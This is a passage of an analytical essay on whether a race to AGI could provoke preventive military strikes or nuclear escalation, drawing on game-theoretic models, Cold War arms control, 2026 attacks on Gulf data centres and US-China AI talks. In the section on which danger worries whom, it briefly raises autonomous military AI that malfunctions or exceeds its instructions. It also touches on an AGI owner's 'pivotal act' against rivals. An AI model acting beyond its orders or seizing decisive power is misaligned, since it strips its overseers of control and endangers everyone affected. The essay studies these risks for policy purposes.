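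Burdette and Demelash think the country leading in AI is more likely to attack than the country in second place. This finding about monopolies conflicts with much of the debate about sabotage, which usually imagines the second-place country attacking the leader. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI knows what it can do and may have better tools for an attack, while a country without it would have to risk war based on a forecast. A pivotal act also involves an AGI owner attacking everyone behind it.

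Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but leaving them ignorant is hard to defend. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

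RAND also recommends spreading out and hardening data centres so that no single attack could stop a country's progress. That would make an attack less effective and more expensive, whereas MAIM relies on AI projects staying vulnerable.

Rendall and colleagues give some political reasons to expect that a nuclear-armed state would not fight. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

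Some American specialists already want the government to plan for such a decision. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that officials run a crisis simulation to work out at what point and how they would act against a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes, who works at CNAS and used to work at the White House, went further at an online event. According to a South China Morning Post article quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he wanted agencies to start identifying what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres.

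CNAS doesn't assume that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. If theft could close the gap in a few months, it would be reckless to try to close it by bombing.

### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

The finance scholar David Tan makes a more pessimistic argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. He compares a nuclear standoff with a race between two states to deploy AGI, and finds that fear of disaster restrains leaders in the standoff but not in the race.

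For the standoff, Tan uses the break-even formula from the discussion of MAIM. If *p* is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *I* its cost and *D* the damage if it fails, the prize must be worth

V* = [*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*] / *p*.

*D* matters here because a state that waits stays safe. The examples below set *I* at 1 and *D* at 100.

In the AGI race, let *q* be the chance that the first AGI is safe, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the state in second place. If the AGI isn't safe, both states suffer *D*. Their payoffs are

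Leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

A state stops caring whether it leads or follows when the two are equal. The term (1 − *q*)*D* appears in both, so it cancels, which leaves

V* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*q*].

Tan expects *S* to be close to zero, because he thinks the winner would dominate everyone else.

| Chance of success (*p* or *q*) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
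|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 10 |

If *S* is zero, the middle column also gives the prize at which deploying AGI becomes worthwhile for a state that counts the possible disaster. Tan calls the gap between the columns the "suicide region". A state in this region expects to lose by deploying AGI but deploys it anyway because it expects to lose more by coming second. If *D* doubled, the gap would grow but the last column wouldn't change.

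The result is even more worrying for a state that considers itself the more careful one. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's an 80 per cent chance. With *D* at 100, going first lowers its expected loss by 10, which outweighs the 1 it gives up by deploying, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Here a larger *D* makes the state hurry more. Supporters of a pivotal act use much the same reasoning when they argue that the careful developer should act before the others.

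The disaster cancels only because the model assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. Suppose there is instead a chance *h* that the rival also holds back and nobody deploys. With *S* at zero, the threshold becomes

V* = [*I* + *h*(1 − *q*)*D*] / *q*.

When *q* is 50 per cent, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival holds back raises the threshold from 2 to 12. When that chance is 100 per cent, the formula is the same as for the nuclear standoff. Tan mentions a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two states can agree to restrain themselves if the danger is large enough. He replies that they describe the choice before a race starts, while he assumes one is already under way.

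He also assumes that the loser can't retaliate, because AGI would give the winner complete control. This is much more doubtful. The winner would first have to neutralize the loser's nuclear deterrent, which would probably take years unless AI sped up the work enormously, and until then the loser could still retaliate.

A working arsenal would protect some of what the loser has, including its independence. This reduces both the value of winning and the harm of losing, which has much the same effect as raising *S*. If *S* rises from zero to 0.4, the threshold at *q* = 50 per cent rises from 2 to 10. If *S* reaches 0.5, neither state has any reason to hurry.

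In this model, nuclear weapons reduce the pressure to race mainly by making it safer to come second. The threat of retaliation helps less. If the loser responded to the winner's AGI with nuclear weapons and both countries were destroyed, that harm would also appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

The states in Tan's model can only lead or follow, but a real government could also attack its rival. With *q* at 50 per cent and *D* at 100, a follower with no share of the prize expects to lose 50. Suppose an attack carries a 20 per cent risk of a nuclear war that costs 100. If there is no war, the attack has a 60 per cent chance of ending the rival's project. The expected loss is 20 from the risk of war plus 16 from the chance that the attack fails without causing a war, or 36 in total. A government that accepted Tan's assumptions might therefore prefer bombing its rival to racing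 or waiting.

### What governments have done about nuclear programs

Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programs several times since 1945, and those decisions are the closest available test of these theories.

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them. Some officers and politicians wanted to attack before the Soviets succeeded. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. NSC-68, a major strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it might not make the Soviet Union surrender. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites within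 a week.

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

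The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, during fighting on their border. By then China had a few nuclear weapons. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack, and China's leaders were alarmed enough to leave Beijing. The Soviet Union didn't attack, and the Soviet and Chinese governments opened talks.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Israeli leaders feared would produce material for a bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program with much more support than before. The program was still running when the Gulf War began in 1991. An attacked AI program might likewise move to smaller, hidden data centres, where foreign governments would find it harder to watch.

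Iran is the most recent case. After the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar but gave enough warning for people to take shelter. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, which suggests the first attack hadn't resolved the dispute.

| Case | Target's nuclear weapons at the time | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet program, 1945–49 | None | No |
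| United States and the Chinese program, 1963–64 | None | No |
| Soviet Union and the Chinese program, 1969 | A few | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | None | Yes |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | None | Yes |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2026 | None | Yes |

None of the targets that were attacked had nuclear weapons, and some targets without them weren't attacked either. This supports RAND's view that preventive war between nuclear powers is unlikely. But there are only six cases, and the comparison with AI isn't exact. In 1964 American officials could tell themselves that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't matter much, but their successors might not say the same about an AI system that could eventually make the whole American arsenal useless.

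### Data centres in the 2026 war

Data centres also became military targets in the war that began in February 2026. BenLurkin (2026), in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, reposted part of a Wall Street Journal report that Iran sent drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf the day after the opening strikes. Six months later, an Amazon facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline.

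Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that damage from Iran's strikes effectively took Amazon's Bahrain region out of service. In the Emirates, Amazon permanently lost data that customers had stored only in one of its three groups of facilities. Iran kept attacking, and in July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, 2026).

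Both sides hit such targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026) cites a CNN count of at least five data centres, including one belonging to a bank in Tehran. Iran justified its attacks on Amazon by saying the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Its Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 29 planned targets, including facilities owned by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

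CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes Iran's strategy as answering military power with economic pain. Iran wasn't trying to stop a superintelligence, but its strategy may have caused some economic pain for the AI industry. The Journal reported that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for a planned five-gigawatt data-centre complex in the Emirates.

The attacks partly answer RAND's question about whether force would work. A country with cheap drones can put a large data centre out of action for months. But it can't destroy the knowledge of how to build an AI, and a developer with copies of its model elsewhere could start again. To halt a large AI program, an attacker would have to hit many sites and keep hitting them.

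The United States didn't use nuclear weapons over Amazon's losses, but that is weak evidence of whether it would use them if a Chinese missile hit a data centre in Virginia. The United States was already at war with Iran, and Amazon's buildings were in countries without nuclear weapons of their own.

### What nuclear doctrines say about other kinds of attack

Most nuclear-armed states have said something publicly about when they might use their weapons, and several do not rule out a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Israel has no published doctrine because it doesn't admit to having nuclear weapons.

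| State | Non-nuclear attacks that might bring a nuclear response |
|---|---|
| United States | A narrow range of attacks with very severe strategic effects (2022 review) |
| Russia | Conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, or attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response (2024 doctrine) |
| China | None, under its promise never to use nuclear weapons first |
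| France | Attacks on its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves vague |
| United Kingdom | Attacks in extreme circumstances of self-defence |
| India | Major biological or chemical attacks |
| Pakistan | No official list, but officials have mentioned large losses of territory or forces, economic strangulation and internal destabilisation |
| North Korea | Attacks on its leaders or nuclear command, including attacks it thinks are imminent (2022 law) |

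None of these policies mentions the loss of an AI program, though several are broad enough to cover one if leaders wanted them to. Britain's comes closest. Britain normally promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their non-proliferation commitments, but since 2021 it has reserved the right to reconsider that promise if emerging technologies could do as much damage as weapons of mass destruction.

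China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is the clearest, but American officials don't entirely trust it. The Pentagon believes China would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command system. It also thinks China might respond this way to an attack with effects comparable to a nuclear strike. An attack that disabled only commercial data centres might stay below that threshold, but one that also broke into military networks might cross it.

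Governments make these statements partly to frighten people, so the statements are better evidence of what a government wants others to fear than of what it would do. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to damage or destroy long-range bombers at several Russian air bases. Russia could have argued that its doctrine covered the attack, because the bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but it responded with conventional missiles and drones. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's territory for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire.

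### After the chips fail

A government that had just lost its AI to an attack would have several choices short of nuclear war. It could hack the attacker's systems, seize its companies' property or bomb its data centres. Bombing would punish the attacker and reduce the lead the victim feared. Iran has already shown that data centres can be bombed cheaply. But if the attacker were an American company, its data centres might be in the United States, and bombing them would risk an American nuclear response.

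Firing nuclear weapons immediately would make much less sense. It wouldn't repair the chips, and it would probably lead to the destruction of the government that ordered it. The leaders might do it if they mistook the attack on their AI for the start of a disarming strike. They would be more likely to make this mistake if civilian and military systems shared the same data centres, or if the missile-warning network failed at the same time.

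They might also reach that decision without making a mistake. After losing bombers, Russia still had submarines and hundreds of land-based missiles, and no reason to think Ukraine could destroy those too. But a government that lost all its advanced AI in a weekend, to an opponent that still had its own, would have to consider how long the rest of its arsenal would last.

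## Does nuclear danger lead rivals to agree on limits?

Leaders who can see how a fight over AI might turn nuclear have good reason to agree on limits before it starts. Cold War history gives some hope that they will. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, and within ten years they had banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, drawn up a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and capped their missile numbers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts now suggest a similar deal on AI.

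But the two governments had also feared nuclear war in the years when they agreed on no limits. The table compares their forces at five points in time and shows what outsiders could check. The warhead counts are rounded estimates.

| Year and event | US warheads | Soviet warheads | What outsiders could check |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1946, Baruch Plan | 9 | 0 | Almost nothing inside the Soviet Union |
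| 1949, first Soviet test | 170 | 1 | Fallout from a test |
| 1963, test ban | 28,000 | 4,000 | Tests in the air, but not all tests underground |
| 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 30,000 | 9,000 | Declared civil nuclear material in states without bombs |
| 1972, limits on missiles and defences | 27,000 | 15,000 | Missile silos, submarines and large radars |

### The Baruch Plan and the American monopoly

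In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

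The two sides disagreed most about the order of these steps. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted every country to ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks first, and to work out the controls later. Baruch's timetable would have made the Soviet Union open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have made the United States give up its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. The Soviet Union also disliked losing its veto in an organisation where the United States could count on most of the votes. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

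Both governments understood how destructive an atomic war would be. Historians still debate whether either expected the other to accept its terms. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

The American monopoly didn't produce an agreement in the next three years either. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted nearly a year. Over those three years, the American stockpile grew from nine bombs to about 170. After the Soviet test in 1949, President Truman feared a nuclear-armed rival and responded mainly by ordering work on a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb.

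This is the closest precedent for a state that hopes to use a large lead in AI to set the terms for everyone else, and it isn't encouraging. The United States offered to share control, but the Soviet Union chose to catch up. Supporters of that strategy could answer that Soviet scientists knew they could build a bomb within a few years, whereas a country watching an AI leader pull further ahead each month might give up. But it might also attack, for the reasons RAND gives.

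### The hotline and the test ban

Fear had a clearer effect after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate by letter, and Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, he had Moscow radio broadcast his reply to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the first "hotline". Both had just experienced the problem, and neither had to reveal a secret or give up a weapon to solve it.

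The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach a deal, but they had other reasons too. Their governments had been discussing a ban since 1958, largely because the public feared radioactive fallout, and both were worried that China would build a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty because they couldn't agree on inspections. Seismometers picked up underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept three at most because Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies.

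The difference between seven inspections and three mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union had 70 suspicious tremors a year, five of which were actually secret nuclear tests. Seven inspections at randomly chosen sites would have about a 42 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and three would have about a 20 per cent chance. Neither number of inspections would reassure a government that expected cheating.

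I give the 1963 test ban more weight than any other case in the Cold War record. The same leaders, in the same summer and with the same memory of Cuba, agreed to ban the tests they could detect from a distance but failed to ban those that needed inspectors to verify. Their fear of war can't explain the difference. They also didn't need equal forces to reach agreement, since the United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But the treaty didn't limit anyone's arsenal, and the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before.

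The crisis also made the arms race worse. Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that his country would never let itself be put in that position again. By 1972 the Soviet stockpile had more than tripled.

### The treaties of 1968 and 1972

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly restrained countries other than the superpowers. The five states that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 could join and keep their weapons, while every other state that joined promised not to get any. In return, the nuclear powers offered help with civil nuclear energy and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty required IAEA inspections of nuclear material in the countries without weapons, but not in the superpowers.

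Fear of nuclear war was part of the reason for this treaty, because every additional nuclear power was another government that might start one. But the superpowers also had selfish reasons to keep the bomb from others, and Moscow particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany. The United States and China might find a similar bargain over AI attractive. They could agree to stop other countries from building the most dangerous systems long before they agreed to limit their own. Such a deal would not limit the two programs most likely to cause a nuclear confrontation.

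In 1972 the superpowers finally agreed on limits. An interim agreement froze their long-range missile launchers for five years, at roughly 2,350 Soviet and 1,700 American. The Americans could accept the smaller number because they had more bombers and were fitting several warheads to each missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two small missile-defence sites, later cut to one. Limiting defences kept both sides open to retaliation, as mutual assured destruction requires.

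Satellites made these limits possible. Each side could photograph the other's silos and count its submarines, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide the silos and submarines from them. Satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. The United States also had little wish to limit them, since it was ahead. Both countries added thousands of warheads to their missiles over the following years.

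No crisis like the one over Cuba led up to the 1972 agreements. Both sides still feared nuclear war, but they also wanted to avoid the cost of missile defences, and President Nixon wanted better relations with Moscow while he tried to get out of Vietnam.

### Why near-equality and inspection mattered more

A freeze keeps each side where it is. In 1946 that would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb, possibly for good. By 1972 both superpowers had second-strike capability, so both could stop there without giving up their security. They had different numbers of weapons, but the difference no longer decided who would survive.

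Inspection also becomes easier when both sides are secure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals need enough monitoring to trust an agreement, but that too much of it can help one of them win a war. Let *n* be the amount of monitoring they need and *t* the most that each can tolerate. An agreement is possible only if

*n* ≤ *t*.

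In 1946 *n* was very large, because inspectors would have had to search a closed country for secret laboratories. Soviet *t* was very small, because the same inspectors could have given American bomber crews a list of targets. By 1972 satellites could monitor weapons without anyone entering the country, and submarines protected each side's deterrent even if the other side knew where all its silos were.

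This implies that China may become more willing to accept inspections as it builds more missiles, because a country with a small arsenal depends more on secrecy to protect it. It also suggests that negotiators should try to limit AI before one country gets far ahead. If the United States proposed a freeze while China was six months behind, China would lose relatively little by accepting. If the United States waited until automated research had put it years ahead, the same offer would look like the Baruch Plan.

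Five cases are too few to show that equality and inspection alone explain the outcomes, and fear probably explains why the governments were negotiating at all. Near-equality also isn't enough to make an agreement last. The United States and Russia had similar arsenals and an established inspection system under New START, but they let it expire.

Recent experience is also evidence against the idea that fear leads rivals to agree on limits. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks nuclear risks have grown considerably over the past several years while the means of managing them have weakened. In 2026 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty couldn't agree on a final document at their five-yearly review, and France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal. The United States is expanding its missile defences. Governments are frightened, but they have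 mostly responded by trying to strengthen deterrence.

### Nuclear talks with China

The United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently rejected three-way cuts with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

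Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that when he asks China to stop building warheads, China asks whether he will cut 2,000 of his own. That cut would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 to 1,700, still almost three times China's. But it would leave the United States with far fewer weapons than Russia, so Trump would have to bring Putin into the deal too. He said the United States needed only about ten nuclear weapons, but that cutting deeply was "a hard thing" for him to do.

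Xi's statement before the summit left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. China may have become slightly more open to negotiating, or the statement may just have been shorter than usual. The three presidents did reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first declared in 1985. Russia had endorsed the same words in January 2022, shortly before it invaded Ukraine. Putin said after the Shenzhen meeting that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions.

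### What the two governments have said about AI

The United States and China have made more progress on AI, though so far they haven't agreed to limit how capable it becomes. In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first such statement by the two countries.

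The promise was easy to make, because neither leader wanted software to decide whether to start a nuclear war. It doesn't stop either country from using AI to interpret warning data or recommend targets, and neither government can check how much thought the other's officers give to a computer's advice.

Before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The presidents then agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, adds that the two militaries would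 conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The two governments use different names for the talks. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after its term for AI in general, while they appear on the Chinese list as the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House says China agreed to the American term. He also reports that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

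The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described somewhat larger ambitions before the Shenzhen meeting, where he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help prepare for an agreement, since inspectors who test models differently may disagree about which ones are dangerous. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

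Trump hadn't changed his mind much by 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good, but China's account of their meeting didn't describe any specific safety mechanism.

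The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect this understanding.

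It covers much more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. It may also require less human control, because an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is "involved" but doesn't have much control. It would not prevent a deliberate attack on a rival's AI program, since a president who ordered one would satisfy the requirement.

Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The same week, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American officials could offer to relax the controls if China agreed to limits, but for now they are using them to widen America's lead, which makes a freeze harder for China to accept.

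Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle, so they may have little time for AI.

### Building confidence without limiting AI

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the new dialogue and alert channel as confidence-building measures. It defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, reducing the risk of accidental escalation. Arms control, by contrast, would limit what they build or how they use it. The American and Chinese measures don't restrain AI development or change which country is ahead, and they include no verification or enforcement.

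The 1963 hotline was a confidence-building measure in this sense, and so was a 1972 agreement setting rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet warships near each other. The two governments signed that agreement the day before they agreed to limit their missiles. Such measures can accompany arms control, but they can also last for years without leading to it.

An AI hotline could still help in a crisis. If an American model broke into a Chinese military network by accident, Washington could tell Beijing so within minutes, which would lower *a*, the chance that China sees an attack on its vital interests. The hotline wouldn't help much after a deliberate attack, because a denial would be false.

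China might also not answer a call. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the doubts of Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Freeman thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided what to say, which may take days. That delay would be far too long during an automated cyberattack.

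### Which danger worries whom

A week before that report, an American and a Chinese expert published proposals that deal directly with nuclear escalation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim might not be able to tell the resulting attack from one its rival had ordered.

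Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command on its own. He also proposes protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, the two countries could use the same words to justify very different amounts of autonomy. He also fears that a defensive AI will respond to suspicious activity so quickly that the other side mistakes the response for an attack. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

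On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

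*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints the full letter, which never mentions nuclear weapons. The signatories fear that automated research could make AI advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They say neither companies nor countries want to slow down alone. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

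Some signatories did make nuclear comparisons, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened an intelligence explosion to a runaway chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Both used nuclear history to describe AI, not to predict a nuclear war over it.

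| Who | Nuclear escalation | Loss of control | Cyberattack or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Humans should decide on nuclear use | AI risks in general | Not mentioned in connection with AI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not mentioned | The main concern | "Emerging risks", unspecified |
| Sisson and Jiang | The main concern | Systems that malfunction or exceed orders | Attacks on vital infrastructure |
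| Xi's government, autumn 2026 | Not mentioned in its summit statements | AI must stay under human control | Misuse and abuse of AI |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Covered only by his remarks on major military actions | Human judgment must stay in command | Chinese models used in cyberattacks |

China raises strategic danger more often through its arms-control diplomats than in its summit statements. Shen Jian, the country's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could affect strategic stability and increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

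None of these people or governments argues for limits on the grounds that one country might go to war to stop another from building superintelligence. When they discuss nuclear weapons, they worry about machines making launch decisions or about accidents that look like attacks. Governments may also fear a war over AI dominance but keep quiet about it, since admitting it could sound like a threat. But diplomats trying to prevent accidents will ask for hotlines and human supervision, and they can get both without limiting AI.

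The letter is different because its signatories want the tools that negotiators would need before they could agree on a slowdown. It appeared only a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. If a frightening event does push the United States and China towards real limits, it may well be a larger incident of that kind. What they can agree on will depend partly on whether anyone has built the inspection tools by then.

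## Who has the authority to stop an AI program?

Inspection tools can help governments find a dangerous AI project, but someone still has to decide whether to stop it. Who has the right to decide matters because the decision affects the country that owns the project and everyone who would suffer in a war over it.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is morally legitimate if it has the right to make rules and penalise those who break them, and sociologically legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. If it has the right, others have a reason to follow even rules they dislike, as club members do once they agree to the club's rules. A government could accept that its data centre is dangerous and still deny that a foreign company has any right to destroy it.

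Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Four questions cover most of their standard:

1. Consent: do those bound by the rules agree to them, and do they keep agreeing?
2. Accountability: can anyone check the decision-makers' conduct and punish them for abusing their power?
3. Fair procedure: do they follow their own rules, respect basic rights, give public reasons and let outsiders challenge them?
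4. Results: do they provide something valuable that people couldn't get otherwise?

Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights to be legitimate. They don't think the consent of governments is enough, because a dictatorship has no legitimacy to confer and a weak country may join only because staying out would do it too much harm. By this standard, China's signature would add little moral authority to an AI treaty, although it would greatly reduce the risk of nuclear war.

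Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the standard, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest looking at whether it shares information. A buyer has good reason to suspect a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it. A state that refuses to open a data centre to inspection gives others similar reason for suspicion, and so does a state that wants to bomb one without showing its evidence.

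### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to deal with a threat to peace, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs".

The UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen to authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. Those members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all have nuclear weapons. If one of them were running a forbidden AI project, it could veto military action against itself.

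In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the UN Security Council is legitimate despite serious flaws. It negotiates in secret, no court can review its decisions, and permanent members face few consequences for misusing the veto. But they deny that it is the only body that could legitimately authorise force. If it repeatedly fails at one of its main tasks, obstructs others and is unlikely to reform, states may try to create something better, as long as they have a reasonable chance of success and little risk of making things worse. Buchanan and Keohane had genocide in mind, but supporters of an AI treaty could argue the same way.

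Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack "occurs", but many lawyers think a state may also act against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the boat. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

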